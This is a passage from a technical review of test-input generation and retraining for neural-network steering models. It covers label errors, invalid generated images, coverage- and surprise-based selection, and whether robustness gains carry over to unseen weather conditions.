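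The corrected label also depends on the car's speed. At 5 metres per second the car covers only 10 metres in two seconds, so the constant-curve angle rises ninefold to 1.5°. A single image does not show the car's speed, and nothing in the scene requires a return in exactly two seconds, so the label is partly a choice about how the car should drive.

DAVE-2's images were also approximations. The left and right cameras supplied two real off-centre views, and the team made the other shifts and all the rotations by transforming the image from the nearest camera. They assumed that everything below the horizon lay on flat ground and everything above it was infinitely far away. This distorts cars, poles, trees and buildings, but Bojarski and colleagues write that the distortions were not a big problem for training. They report no comparison with uncorrected labels, so the benefit of correcting the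 labels is unknown.

An error of 0.17° is easy to miss in an offline test. On the scale Tian and colleagues use, where 25° equals 1, it is 0.007, and its square is about 0.00005. For simple transformations, they also limit how far the average error may differ from that on the originals, to 0.03 in most of their reported results. This check misses the error too, because it is calculated from the model's predictions and the inherited labels. If a model ignores the shift and still predicts zero, its measured error does not change, so the transformation passes even though the correct angle is different.

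### How wrong labels move the prediction

The effect of wrong labels is simple to calculate when the network has no way to tell the affected images from the others. Suppose the correct angle for a group of indistinguishable images is θ. A fraction p of them carry the label θ + b, and the rest carry θ. If the network predicts a for all of them, its mean squared error is

(1 − p)(a − θ)² + p(a − θ − b)²

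The error is smallest where its derivative with respect to a is zero:

2(1 − p)(a − θ) + 2p(a − θ − b) = 0

This gives a = θ + p·b, so the best prediction moves by p times the error in the labels.

In the half-metre example, θ is 0.17° and the inherited label is zero, so b is −0.17°. If 30% of the images from that position carry the wrong label, the network learns to steer 0.12°. Holding that angle, the car would need about 2.4 seconds to reach the centre instead of two. If 90% of the labels are wrong, the angle falls to 0.017° and the car would need more than six seconds. The 90% figure may be closer to practice, because human drivers seldom drift half a metre off centre, so the generator could supply nearly all the images from that position.

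Label errors do less harm if they cancel out. If as many labels are too far left as too far right, by the same amount, the average error is zero and the best prediction is still θ, although the network needs more images to learn it. If the network is trained with absolute error instead of squared error, the best prediction is the median label, which is correct as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

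The calculation does not apply if the network can tell the generated images from normal ones. A translated image may have a black strip along one edge, and the network could learn to output a different steering angle whenever that strip is present. Its steering on normal images would then degrade less, but it would also learn little about recovering from a real off-centre position.

### How often generators spoil the image or its label

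The best evidence on invalid images comes from research on image classifiers. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared five generators, including a version of DeepXplore, on images of handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and everyday objects. They recruited 220 people to say what the generated images showed. An image counted as valid if two people agreed that it showed something from the task.

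People recognised 81% of DeepXplore's handwritten digits and 77% of its house numbers. Some of the others were almost completely black or white because the program had changed the brightness too much. Among the recognisable images, 92% of the handwritten digits and 79% of the house numbers still showed the original digit, so roughly three quarters of all the handwritten digits and three fifths of all the house numbers were recognisable and correctly labelled.

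An image can also look convincing but have the wrong label. Sinvad, which uses a generative network, produced recognisable house numbers 90% of the time, but only 9% of those kept their original digit. Across all five generators, an average of 38% of recognisable house numbers kept their digit. Riccio and Tonella started every digit search from a 5, so the rates might differ for other digits.

The equivalent problem in steering is a realistic road that bends the wrong way. The diffusion study checked for this automatically by marking the road in the original and edited images and comparing the two areas. The check discarded about 48% of the images from a model that edits the whole image from a written instruction. It discarded less than 1% when the generator kept the road pixels and repainted only the surroundings, and 12% when a further step refined the whole image.

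The survey also tested the automatic check. Participants reached a clear verdict on 51 pairs that the check had accepted, and judged that three of them (6%) showed different roads. Of the 36 rejected pairs, they judged that 16 (44%) showed the same road. The paper reports these errors as 3% and 18% of all the pairs, which makes the check's rejections look more accurate than they were.

Even a 6% rate of altered roads can be serious when a team keeps only the failures. Suppose a model fails on 5% of correctly labelled images. On images with an altered road, it usually follows the new road correctly, but the test compares its answer with the old angle and reports a failure 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 accepted images, the 60 with altered roads produce 48 reported failures, and the other 940 produce 47. About half of the reported failures would then have wrong labels, and retraining on them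 would train the model away from correct steering. The 5% and 80% rates are invented, but wrong labels will be overrepresented among the failures whenever wrongly labelled images fail the test more often than correctly labelled ones.

Generators trained to target the steering output directly may be especially prone to damaging the image. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) reports on three diffusion-based variants trained this way. In one check, all 36 images they made from 12 source frames were scene failures, while images from variants aimed at a different driving network stayed close to their target images. The researchers attribute the failures to an unstable training objective or unstable saved models, so the result may not apply to other generators of this kind.

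### Does filtering improve retraining?

Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, compared filtered and unfiltered failures. He generated errors for two image classifiers and scored each image by how far it was from the training data. He then added 10,000 errors to the original training set, chosen in one of three ways: at random, only from images similar to the training data, or only from dissimilar ones.

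The classifiers retrained on similar images were 10.05% more accurate than those retrained on random errors. With only dissimilar images, accuracy fell by an average of 54.62%. Each version received the same number of new images, so the difference cannot be due to the amount of data. But the test set consisted of 2,000 other generated errors, not clean images. It is also unclear whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. Berend's filter did not check the labels, so a house number that had changed from 5 to 1 could pass because it resembled the training data.

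In *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing*, a classifier of everyday objects had 76.15% accuracy before retraining. Retraining on DeepTest's images lowered this to 72.16%, while retraining on images from DeepHunter, a generator that allows only one geometric change per image, raised it to 78.86%. This also fits the explanation that repeated changes make the original label wrong.

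However, the generators also differed in the kinds and numbers of images they supplied. The paper reports 7,455 failures for DeepHunter and only 614 for DeepTest, apparently under the same setting. Mixing 614 images into the full training set of more than a million seems unlikely to cause a four-point drop, so the retraining probably gave them much more weight. The experiment therefore cannot isolate the effect of wrong labels.

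The diffusion study retrained its steering models on a mixture of original and generated images, and misbehaviour in the simulator's own weather and lighting conditions fell by 35.2% on average. It did not also retrain models on unfiltered images, so the filter's contribution is unknown. A useful comparison would train both versions on the same number of images and exclude those whose road had changed from only one version.

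Researchers continue to build filters into their generators. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola (2021) found that three earlier techniques all produced many invalid inputs, and proposed a method that generates only valid ones. *DiffGAN* (2024) describes a generator that still needs a two-stage filter for its final images.

### Why some extreme images are worth keeping

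A filter that removes images unlike the training data can also remove the conditions a developer most needs to add. If all the recorded drives are sunny, the filter may remove a valid image of the same road at night.

Riccio and Tonella found many mistakes of this kind. Their two automatic validators learned what the training images looked like and rejected anything too different. Each rejected at least 60 of the 93 DeepXplore handwritten digits on which people agreed, although people recognised all the rejected digits. Slight changes to the normally black background were enough to cause the rejections. On photographs of everyday objects, the same validators accepted every image, including some that people found meaningless.

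The diffusion study's results are a reason to keep unusual images whose road is unchanged. The study grouped its settings by their distance from the training data, and the most distant group contained dust storms, forests and night. In that group, Epoch left the road or collided in up to 87.5% of the track's sections, compared with at most 25% in familiar settings. Some of these failures may come from unrealistic images, because the highest rates occurred with the editing method that people rated least realistic. But discarding the whole group would remove most of the evidence about unfamiliar conditions.

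Bojarski and colleagues also deliberately drew their artificial shifts and rotations from a distribution with twice the spread they had measured in human drivers, even though larger changes distorted the images more visibly. With corrected steering labels, these extreme positions were useful examples of how to recover.

When an image hides the road completely, the original angle may be correct for the location but impossible to infer from the image. If a team trains on many white images with their original labels, squared error pushes the network towards the average of those labels. That average is close to zero if left and right bends are balanced, so the network would learn to go straight whenever the image is blank. Slowing down or returning control to the driver would be safer, but a model that outputs only a steering angle can't do either.

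## Does selecting inputs by coverage or surprise make retraining more effective?

A test generator can produce thousands of correctly labelled images, more than a team may want to check or train on. Many researchers have proposed choosing among them by how they activate the network's neurons. They hypothesize that an image that activates the neurons in a new way contains something the model has not learned, so training on it should help more than training on one that produces a familiar pattern.

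A weaker claim is that images selected by coverage or surprise are more likely to make the model fail. This can be true even if retraining on them is no more effective. Suppose a model fails on 100 consecutive foggy frames. A method that selects all 100 finds many failures, but most of the frames add little to the training data because they show almost the same piece of road. A failing image may also be unreadable or mislabeled.

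To test the hypothesis fairly, researchers would select the same number of images from the same pool twice, once by the proposed measure and once at random. They would then train a model on each set for the same length of time and compare the two models on images used to train neither.

### Measuring surprise

Neuron coverage describes a whole set of images and gives little information about any single one. To score individual images, Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed surprise adequacy in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. It measures how far a network's internal activations on an input lie from those on its training data. Their program runs every training image through the network and records the outputs of a chosen group of neurons. The list of outputs for one image x is its activation trace, α(x). The program then compares a new image's trace with the recorded ones.

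The likelihood-based form, LSA, estimates how densely the training traces lie around the new trace:

f̂(x) = (1/n) Σ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ))

LSA(x) = −log f̂(x)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training images, and K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when two traces are identical and falls towards zero as the distance between them grows. Where training traces are rare, f̂ is small and LSA is large.

Suppose a single neuron's outputs on three training images were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the bell curve has a width (standard deviation) of 0.1. A new image with an output of 0.3 has an f̂ of about 2.9 and an LSA of −1.1, while one with an output of 0.8 has an f̂ of 0.00045 and an LSA of 7.7. The estimate becomes impractical with too many neurons, so Kim and colleagues used one layer at a time and left out neurons whose output hardly varied.

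The distance-based form, DSA, works only for classifiers. Let xₐ be the training image with the closest trace to x among those that the model puts in the same class as x. Let x_b be the training image with the closest trace to xₐ among those in other classes. Then

DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(xₐ)‖ / ‖α(xₐ) − α(x_b)‖

Suppose a new image of a 7 is 2 away from the nearest training image of a 7, and that training image is 4 away from the nearest image of another digit. DSA is then 0.5. If the new image were 6 away from the same training image, DSA would be 1.5. DSA can't be computed for a steering model, which has no classes, so Kim and colleagues used only LSA for driving.

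They also defined surprise coverage, which divides the scores up to a chosen limit U into equal segments and measures the share of segments that contain at least one image's score. Adding 2,100 DeepXplore images to the 5,614 Udacity test images raised surprise coverage for a DAVE-2 model from 30% to 76%, but raised neuron coverage only from 79.6% to 83.1%. Surprise coverage was more sensitive to the new images, but that alone doesn't show that using it to select images makes retraining more effective.

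### Retraining on 100 images from each surprise range

Kim and colleagues tested surprise as a way to select retraining inputs for the DAVE-2 model and two image classifiers, one trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and the other on CIFAR-10's small photographs of ten kinds of object. The candidate inputs for the classifiers were adversarial images made by five methods. For DAVE-2, they were images that DeepXplore had changed by adding one rectangle, adding several small ones or altering the lighting.

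The researchers divided the scores from 0 to U into four overlapping ranges: the lowest quarter, the lower half, the lower three quarters and the whole range. From each range they drew 100 images at random, trained the existing model on them for five more epochs, and repeated this 20 times. They expected the widest range to give the best results.

Selecting inputs from the whole range of surprise often made retraining more effective for the classifiers, giving the highest average accuracy in 13 of 20 comparisons. The largest improvement that the paper highlights, a relative gain of 77.5%, comes from an MNIST comparison. Accuracy on one type of adversarial image was 15.60% after retraining on the least surprising quarter of inputs and 27.69% after retraining on the whole range. That is a difference of 12 percentage points, and the better model still misclassified 72% of the images.

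The DAVE-2 results are different. The table gives the mean squared error on each kind of generated image.

| Images used for retraining | One rectangle | Several rectangles | Changed lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4212 | 0.0964 | 0.3822 |
| Lowest quarter of surprise | 0.0586 | 0.0539 | 0.0573 |
| Lower half | 0.0540 | 0.0562 | 0.0560 |
| Lower three quarters | 0.0554 | 0.0544 | 0.0570 |
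| Whole range | 0.0553 | 0.0561 | 0.0601 |

Retraining on inputs from the whole range never gave the lowest error, and with changed lighting it gave the highest. Retraining on any of the sets reduced the error by at least 0.04, while the choice of range changed it by less than 0.005, and chance could explain much of that smaller difference. With changed lighting, the error was 0.0028 higher for the whole range than for the lowest quarter, but the standard error of this difference, calculated from the reported variation between runs, is also 0.0028.

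Even the classifier results support selection by surprise less than they seem to. Drawing 100 images at random from the whole range excludes only images with scores above U, so it is nearly the same as drawing them at random from the whole pool. The experiment therefore suggests that training only on unsurprising images can do harm, but it doesn't show that selecting by surprise is better than choosing images at random.

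The DAVE-2 figures also call for caution because all twelve errors after retraining lie between 0.054 and 0.060, whatever the type of image. In Du and colleagues' test, an MSE of 0.036 was hardly better than always predicting zero. If the two studies used the same scale, the retrained DAVE-2 models may have learned little more than to output a small angle for every image. This is possible because the team appears to have trained them on the 100 new images without the original data. The team tested them on all the generated images, including those 100, and did not measure their error on clean images.

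### Does robustness rise with coverage?

Several studies have examined whether coverage is related to robustness, which in this research usually means resistance to adversarial images. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They attacked each one with three methods and retrained it separately on the images from each attack, producing 75 more models. For each retrained model, they calculated how much the adversarial images had raised coverage and how much robustness had changed. They measured robustness with the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a network's output can change with its input, and the CLEVER score, an estimate of the smallest change to an image that would alter its classification.

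They compared the two changes with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite and close to 0 if they are unrelated. They found no significant correlation for any coverage criterion except one, which correlated negatively with the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

Dong and colleagues retrained their models with all the successful adversarial images from each attack, without using coverage to choose among them. They found that a large rise in coverage does not predict a large rise in robustness across different models. A developer with one model and one pool of images might still benefit from choosing by coverage.

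Yan, Tao and colleagues came closer to testing such a choice in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020). For each of eight image classifiers, they used a large pool of adversarial images. At each step, they added to the training data the 250 images that raised coverage most and retrained the model, until they had added 2,500. If higher coverage leads to a better model, robustness should rise from step to step. None of their 11 measures rose steadily, and the correlations between coverage and robustness were mostly weak.

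Requiring a steady rise is strict, because ordinary variation between training runs can cause a drop at any step. Yan and colleagues also did not retrain on 250 randomly chosen images per step for comparison. Their results are a good reason not to treat rising coverage as a sign of progress, but they do not show whether selecting images by coverage yields better ones than selecting at random.

In another experiment, Yan and colleagues compared retraining on coverage-guided images with adversarial training, which uses the network's gradients to make new difficult images throughout training. Each method mainly helped against its own kind of image. The replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, also retrained models and confirmed that coverage-driven generators were less effective than gradient-based ones. It also found that adversarial training did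 not repair the failures that the coverage-driven generators uncovered.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied two variants of the DAVE-2 steering model and six image classifiers in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified two adversarial attacks to also spread activity more evenly across each layer's neurons, which raises neuron coverage. Using different settings, they produced 2,095 sets totaling more than 200,000 images and compared each set's coverage with how often its images fooled the model.

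Harel-Canada and colleagues measured how coverage correlates with failures and with the naturalness of the images, combining results from steering models and classifiers. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and failures, while 33 showed a negative one. Images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher. Of the 64 correlations with naturalness, 44 were negative and only one was strongly positive. The study did not retrain the models, so it directly tests only whether coverage helps find failures. It matters indirectly for retraining because unnatural images may be poor training data.

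### Finer criteria and other replies

One response to these results is that neuron coverage is too crude. It counts a neuron that barely exceeds the threshold the same as one with an extreme output, and a small set of images can cover nearly all neurons. In Yan and colleagues' study, the original data already reached 100% coverage at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, so new images could not raise it.

The best-known finer criterion is k-multisection neuron coverage, or KMNC. It takes the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data and divides it into k equal sections. For a network with N neurons,

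KMNC = (number of sections that at least one image reaches) / (k · N)

If a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 10, two images with outputs of 0.23 and 0.28 cover one section, while outputs of 0.23 and 0.81 cover two. Related criteria count outputs outside the training range or are based on the most active neurons in each layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) also describes criteria for how neurons in one layer affect those in the next, and *NPC* (2022) proposes one based on paths through the network.

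A finer count does not necessarily help with choosing individual images. Kim and colleagues point out that any image that keeps every neuron within its training range has a KMNC of exactly 1/k, so the criterion cannot rank such images individually. Dong and colleagues and Yan and colleagues tested several of the finer criteria, including KMNC, and found no dependable link to robustness.

*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) is more favourable to coverage. It finds some uses for coverage in judging how effective a test set is, and concludes that structural criteria, which count neurons or connections, complement non-structural ones such as surprise. These findings support using coverage in testing but leave open whether it improves retraining. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation,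 but they do not call it useless.

Another reply is that selection should depend on how far an image lies from the training data. Distribution-aware test selection (DAT) selects similar images that the model is uncertain about and picks randomly among dissimilar ones. It follows similar reasoning to Berend's filter but keeps some unusual images. DAT measures uncertainty from class probabilities. For example, a classifier that gives two digits 50% each is less certain than one that gives a single digit 95%. Ordinary steering models output an angle without probabilities, so developers cannot use DAT on them without changing the model.

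### A comparison on steering models from 2026

The most relevant evidence comes from *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compares 15 selection methods, including random choice, on images, text and Android apps. Ten of the methods can be used for steering, and the team tested these on three DAVE-2 variants and on Epoch, the model from DeepTest's retraining experiment.

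The team used the 5,614 Udacity test images as a pool for all four models, and four more pools for Epoch only. In three of these, half the images were unchanged and half were corrupted with effects such as blur and weather, altered by adversarial attacks, or taken from another driving dataset. The fourth contained more sharp turns than usual. Every method selected 50, 100, 150 and 200 images from each pool. The team added the selected images to the original training data, retrained the model and tested it on the images left in the pool.

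Zhang and colleagues define a steering model's accuracy as 1 − RMSE, expressed as a percentage, so a gain of one point means the RMSE fell by 0.01. PACE, which clusters the images and takes representative ones from each cluster, gave the highest average gain, 5.25 points. STD, which uses a separate, pre-trained network to describe each image and selects a set with varied descriptions, gave 5.24. Neuron coverage found the most failures in six of the eight pools but did not give the largest gain from retraining.

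The results differ greatly between pools, which the averages don't show. The table gives the results for Epoch in four of the pools, averaged over the four selection sizes, which have a mean of 125 images. The failure count is also averaged over error limits from 0° to 25°.

| Selection method | Failures selected, adversarial pool | Gain, adversarial pool | Gain, unchanged images | Gain, corrupted pool | Gain, pool with other dataset |
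|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56 | about 23 | −1.37 | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Neuron coverage | 122 | 35.8 | −1.49 | −0.18 | 0.49 |
| LSA | 54 | 39.5 | −1.86 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| STD | 55 | 40.2 | −2.15 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| PACE | 59 | 40.7 | −2.38 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

The figure of 23 for random choice is calculated from the study's averages; the other figures are as reported.

Nearly all the images that neuron coverage selected from the adversarial pool caused failures, compared with fewer than half of those PACE selected. But retraining on PACE's images gave a gain almost five points higher. This result from a steering model is direct evidence that the set with the most failures is not always the best training set.

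Selecting inputs by surprise or diversity also worked much better than selecting them at random in this pool, which is the strongest support for the retraining hypothesis on a steering model. But a car would encounter adversarial images only if someone had attacked its camera or software.

In the other three pools in the table, random choice did better than all four methods. Without the adversarial pool, the average gain over the remaining seven falls to 0.19 points for PACE and 0.25 for STD. Many of the differences are only a few tenths of a point, and Zhang and colleagues ran the methods with a random element three times and LSA only once. These results therefore don't establish that random choice is better, but they show no useful advantage for selection under more ordinary conditions.

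As in DeepTest's experiment, the retraining images came from the same drive as the test images in the unchanged pools, which should have helped every method. Even so, all ten methods reduced Epoch's accuracy on those test images.

The accuracy scale is as uncertain as DeepXplore's, because Epoch's starting accuracy of 98.41% would mean an implausibly low RMSE of 0.016. This uncertainty affects estimates of the gains in degrees but matters less for comparing methods within the study.

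### Why the most failures may not make the best training set

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests why variety could matter more than the number of failures. They grouped a steering model's failures into clusters of similar images and retrained the model on 85% of one cluster. Across three clusters, accuracy rose by an average of 87 points on the rest of the same cluster and 19 points on other clusters. If most of the selected inputs show one kind of failure, retraining may repair that kind and leave most of the others. But part of the 87-point gain could come from near-identical frames being used for both retraining and testing.

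The gap between finding failures and improving the model is even clearer in the classifiers. DSA found the most misclassified inputs in almost all of the 22 classification tests, an average of 105 out of 125 selected, but retraining on its selections lowered accuracy by an average of 0.28 points. KMNC had the highest average gain for classifiers, 4.37 points, which is some support for using finer coverage. PACE gained 4.15 points and took about a hundredth of the time to select its inputs. DAT, designed specifically for retraining, gained 4.01 points.

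Results from classifiers can also be misleading for steering models. In a pool that was half adversarial handwritten digits, neuron coverage selected an average of fewer than two failures among 125 inputs, while random selection picked 61. In the adversarial steering pool, 122 of the 125 inputs selected by neuron coverage were failures.

The number of selected images matters too. Across all tasks, STD's average gain rose from 0.89 points with 50 images to 4.76 with 200, which moved it from last place to first. A ranking based on one selection size may therefore not hold for another.

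For steering models, adding the new images to the original data worked better on average than training on them alone, but this was because of the adversarial pool. Over the other seven pools, training on the selected images alone gained an average of 0.78 points, compared with 0.27 for the mixture. That difference is larger than the one between PACE and STD, so whether the original data is included may matter more than the selection method.

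A team can also select training data by its measured effect on driving. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) does this for planners, networks that predict a car's trajectory. Its method divides recorded driving clips into clusters, estimates how data from each cluster affects several driving scores, and chooses the mixture with the best combined score. Clips of winding roads, for example, might improve lane keeping but make the ride less comfortable. The method was not designed for failure-inducing images, but a team could apply it to them by adding small batches of different kinds, retraining, and keeping the kinds that improve results on roads not used for training. This would require more training runs than scoring images by coverage or surprise, but it would measure the improvement directly.

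## Do the gains extend to conditions the test generator never produced?

Retraining can overfit a steering model to the test generator, so that error falls on new images from that generator but not under other conditions. For example, the model can get better at handling fog generated by one program without improving in other bad weather. Tian and colleagues could not have noticed this because they used the same fog and rain effects for retraining and testing.

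A team can check whether the gains extend to new conditions by testing the retrained model on a transformation held out of retraining, such as glare after retraining on fog and blur. A stricter check uses test images from another generator, such as a driving simulator that renders its own fog. Real bad-weather footage is stricter still, and closest to what a developer cares about.

### A steering model with one weight

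A simple example shows how retraining can help in one condition and do harm in another. Suppose each image supplies a single signal, which the model multiplies by a weight w to predict the steering angle. In clear weather the signal equals the correct angle θ, so w = 1 gives no error. Fog makes bends look fainter and halves the signal, so the same model predicts half the correct angle. Its mean squared error in fog is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 times the mean squared angle.

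Now retrain the model on equal shares of clear and foggy images. The error to minimize is

½(w − 1)² + ½(w/2 − 1)²

and its derivative is zero when

(w − 1) + ½(w/2 − 1) = 0

This gives w = 1.2. The table compares the two weights and adds two conditions that were not in the training data: dusk, which multiplies the signal by 0.6, and glare, which multiplies it by 1.5.

| Condition | Signal | Error with w = 1 | Error with w = 1.2 |
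|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | θ | 0 | 0.04 |
| Fog | 0.5θ | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Dusk | 0.6θ | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Glare | 1.5θ | 0.25 | 0.64 |

Training on fog halved the error at dusk, because both weaken the signal, but more than doubled it under glare, which exaggerates the signal. Whether the gains appear to extend to new conditions therefore depends on which conditions are held out for testing.

A larger network could avoid the compromise between clear weather and fog. It might recognise fog from the picture's low contrast and use a weight of 2 in fog and 1 in clear weather, which would make both errors zero. But the training data would still not determine what the network does under glare.

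Suppose the weather multiplies the signal by a factor c, which the network can estimate from the picture. The network could learn to weight the signal by 1/c or by 3 − 2c. Both rules give 1 in clear weather (c = 1) and 2 in fog (c = 0.5), so both fit the training data. Under glare (c = 1.5), the first rule gives a weight of 2/3 and exactly the right angle, but the second gives a weight of zero, so the car would drive straight on at every bend. Adding thinner fog to the training data would expose the error in the second rule, since at c = 0.75 it gives 1.5 instead of the correct 1.33. But it would not rule out a network that uses 1/c in fog and a different rule when the signal is stronger than normal.

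### Training classifiers on one kind of noise

Early evidence came from image classifiers. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on pictures of 16 kinds of object, with a single kind of distortion applied to the pictures for each copy. The networks did better than people on the distortion they had trained on, but on other distortions the training sometimes helped slightly and sometimes did harm.

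In the most striking failure, a network trained on either salt-and-pepper noise or uniform noise was close to guessing when tested on the other, though the two look much alike to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise makes each pixel randomly lighter or darker.

Training on a wider range of distortions did not solve the problem of generalizing to unseen ones. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on every distortion except uniform noise, and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Both did well on the eight distortions they had seen but reached only about 11–14% accuracy on the one left out. Guessing would give 6%, and a network trained on the omitted noise scored above 70%.

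Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, obtained a more encouraging result with weaker noise. They took a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained it further with random noise on half of the images. They tested it on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's pictures. On the corruptions that were not noise, such as blur, fog and compression, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. The team chose the strength of the noise by its results on the same benchmark, which probably inflates the figure a little, but the result still shows that training on one simple transformation can help with quite different ones.

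Rusak and colleagues also tested networks trained on adversarial images, an extreme kind of failure-inducing input. One such ResNet-50 reached 32.0% accuracy on the corruptions other than noise, ten points below the ordinary network, and fog and reduced contrast were among its weakest conditions. Its accuracy on clean images was also about 15 points lower, so much of the drop may be because the network had become worse at recognising objects in any conditions.

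### When is a transformation really new?

Similarity may explain why some studies found that gains carried over and others did not. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, proposed that training on a transformation helps with other transformations that change the image in a similar way. To measure similarity, they ran images through a network before and after a transformation t and averaged the change in its last hidden layer. Call this average change f(t). The distance between a set of training transformations A and a test corruption c is then

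d(A, c) = min ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖

where the minimum is over the transformations a in A, and f̄(c) is the average of f over examples of the corruption.

Suppose a corruption changes two features by (4, 0), and three training transformations change them by (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5). The nearest transformation, (3, 0), is 1 away from the corruption, so d is 1, even though their average change is 3.3 away. Mintun and colleagues used the nearest transformation because a network may need only a few similar examples to cope with a corruption.

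They tested the idea on 512 training schemes, made from all combinations of nine basic transformations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, a smaller distance was clearly associated with a lower error. For example, none of the schemes contained motion blur, but some overlaid shifted copies of an image, which looks much like it. Networks trained that way handled motion blur better. Training can therefore help with a corruption missing from the training data if the data includes a transformation with a similar effect.

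Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark from ten corruptions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C but equally hard for an ordinary network. Every augmentation method they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, reduced the error by 8.8 percentage points on ImageNet-C but only 1.1 on the new corruptions. AugMix, which combines several kinds of transformation, kept more of its advantage, with reductions of 8.9 and 5.3 points. A broad mixture is more likely to include a transformation similar to a new corruption. The researchers recommend holding out dissimilar transformations for the final test, and mention glare as a condition that might cause a driving system with good benchmark scores to fail.

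Scores on the older benchmarks have continued to rise. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) reached 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted small photographs, by training on computer-generated images redrawn in different artistic styles. They found that this worked well with some standard augmentation methods but not with others. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness to corruptions.

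A high score on ImageNet-C may no longer show that a model can handle new conditions. *LAION-C* (2025) notes that large web image collections already contain blur and compression, so models trained on them have already seen most of ImageNet-C's corruptions. It introduces six kinds of distortion designed to be unfamiliar even to these models, and finds that they are still a serious challenge, including for GPT-4o. Steering models have usually been trained on far narrower data, often a few sunny drives, which may not include even ordinary rain.

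### From pixel filters to simulated weather

*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* provides the strongest evidence from steering models that gains can extend beyond the transformations used in retraining. The team collected 38 kinds of image perturbation from earlier research and kept 32, dropping those such as rotation and shear that could make the correct steering unclear. Many of the 32 look nothing like weather, including noise, blur, false colours and zigzag lines drawn across the picture. Each came in five strengths, the strongest just below the point at which the researchers could no longer understand the scene.

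One experiment used SegFormer, a network that labels every pixel of an image with a class such as road, car or building. The researchers trained it on three computer-rendered drives in clear weather, then for one more epoch on perturbed images from a fourth drive. They tested it on a fifth drive, which the dataset provides in several kinds of weather. They measured intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area the two cover.

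The score rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog and from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain. The perturbations included synthetic fog and snow but no rain, so the score rose more in the condition missing from the retraining data. On clear images it rose by only 0.055, from 0.663 to 0.718.

The steering experiment used what the team calls continuous learning, in which a model learns from new data collected while it drives. A version of DAVE-2 that controls steering and speed drove on two new roads in the Udacity simulator with perturbed camera images. As it drove, the team recorded the commands that a conventional controller, given the course of the road, would have issued. They trained DAVE-2 on these images and commands for one epoch, then tested it on other roads in the simulator's own weather and lighting.

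| Condition | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 | 3 |
| Fog | 12 | 6 |
| Rain | 8 | 3 |
| Snow | 9 | 3 |
| Dawn | 6 | 5 |
| Moonlight | 11 | 3 |
| Starry night | 11 | 3 |
| Dark and overcast | 7 | 2 |

The paper describes 15 test roads, but its success rates match its failure counts only if there were 14. It also reports a 5% success rate for the original model in dark and overcast conditions, but seven failures on 14 roads would make that rate 50%. The headline improvement of 80 points in that condition is therefore probably a misprint, and the real improvement was probably about 36 points. The largest gains were in moonlight and starlight, where success rose from 21% to 78%.

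These results suggest that the gains extend beyond the transformations used in retraining. The simulator rendered weather differently from the pixel filters, and none of the filters simulated rain. Some of the other conditions were less new than they seem. Night, for example, resembles an image darkened by a filter.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the perturbations. The retrained model had also trained on new roads, and the team did not train a comparison model on the same roads with unperturbed images. The way they collected the data may also have helped. The model drove badly on perturbed images, so the car must often have been off centre when the controller recorded its command, which would have given the new data many examples of how to recover. Such examples are useful in any conditions. However, the retrained model failed on only two fewer roads in clear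 conditions, compared with five fewer in rain and eight fewer in moonlight, so a general improvement in driving could explain the whole result only if it mattered much more in those last two conditions.

Without a comparison model, gains from extra training can be mistaken for gains from new data, as happened in an experiment with a newer driving model. *LaWanle* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with altered route instructions so that it would rely more on its camera. Two versions of this training raised the model's score on one benchmark by 0.082 and 0.094, but not on two others. The researchers concluded that most of the gain came from the extra training, because the score of a comparison model trained for just as many steps without new data rose by 0.050. Before making that comparison, they had thought the method worked.

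### Real mud on a real windshield

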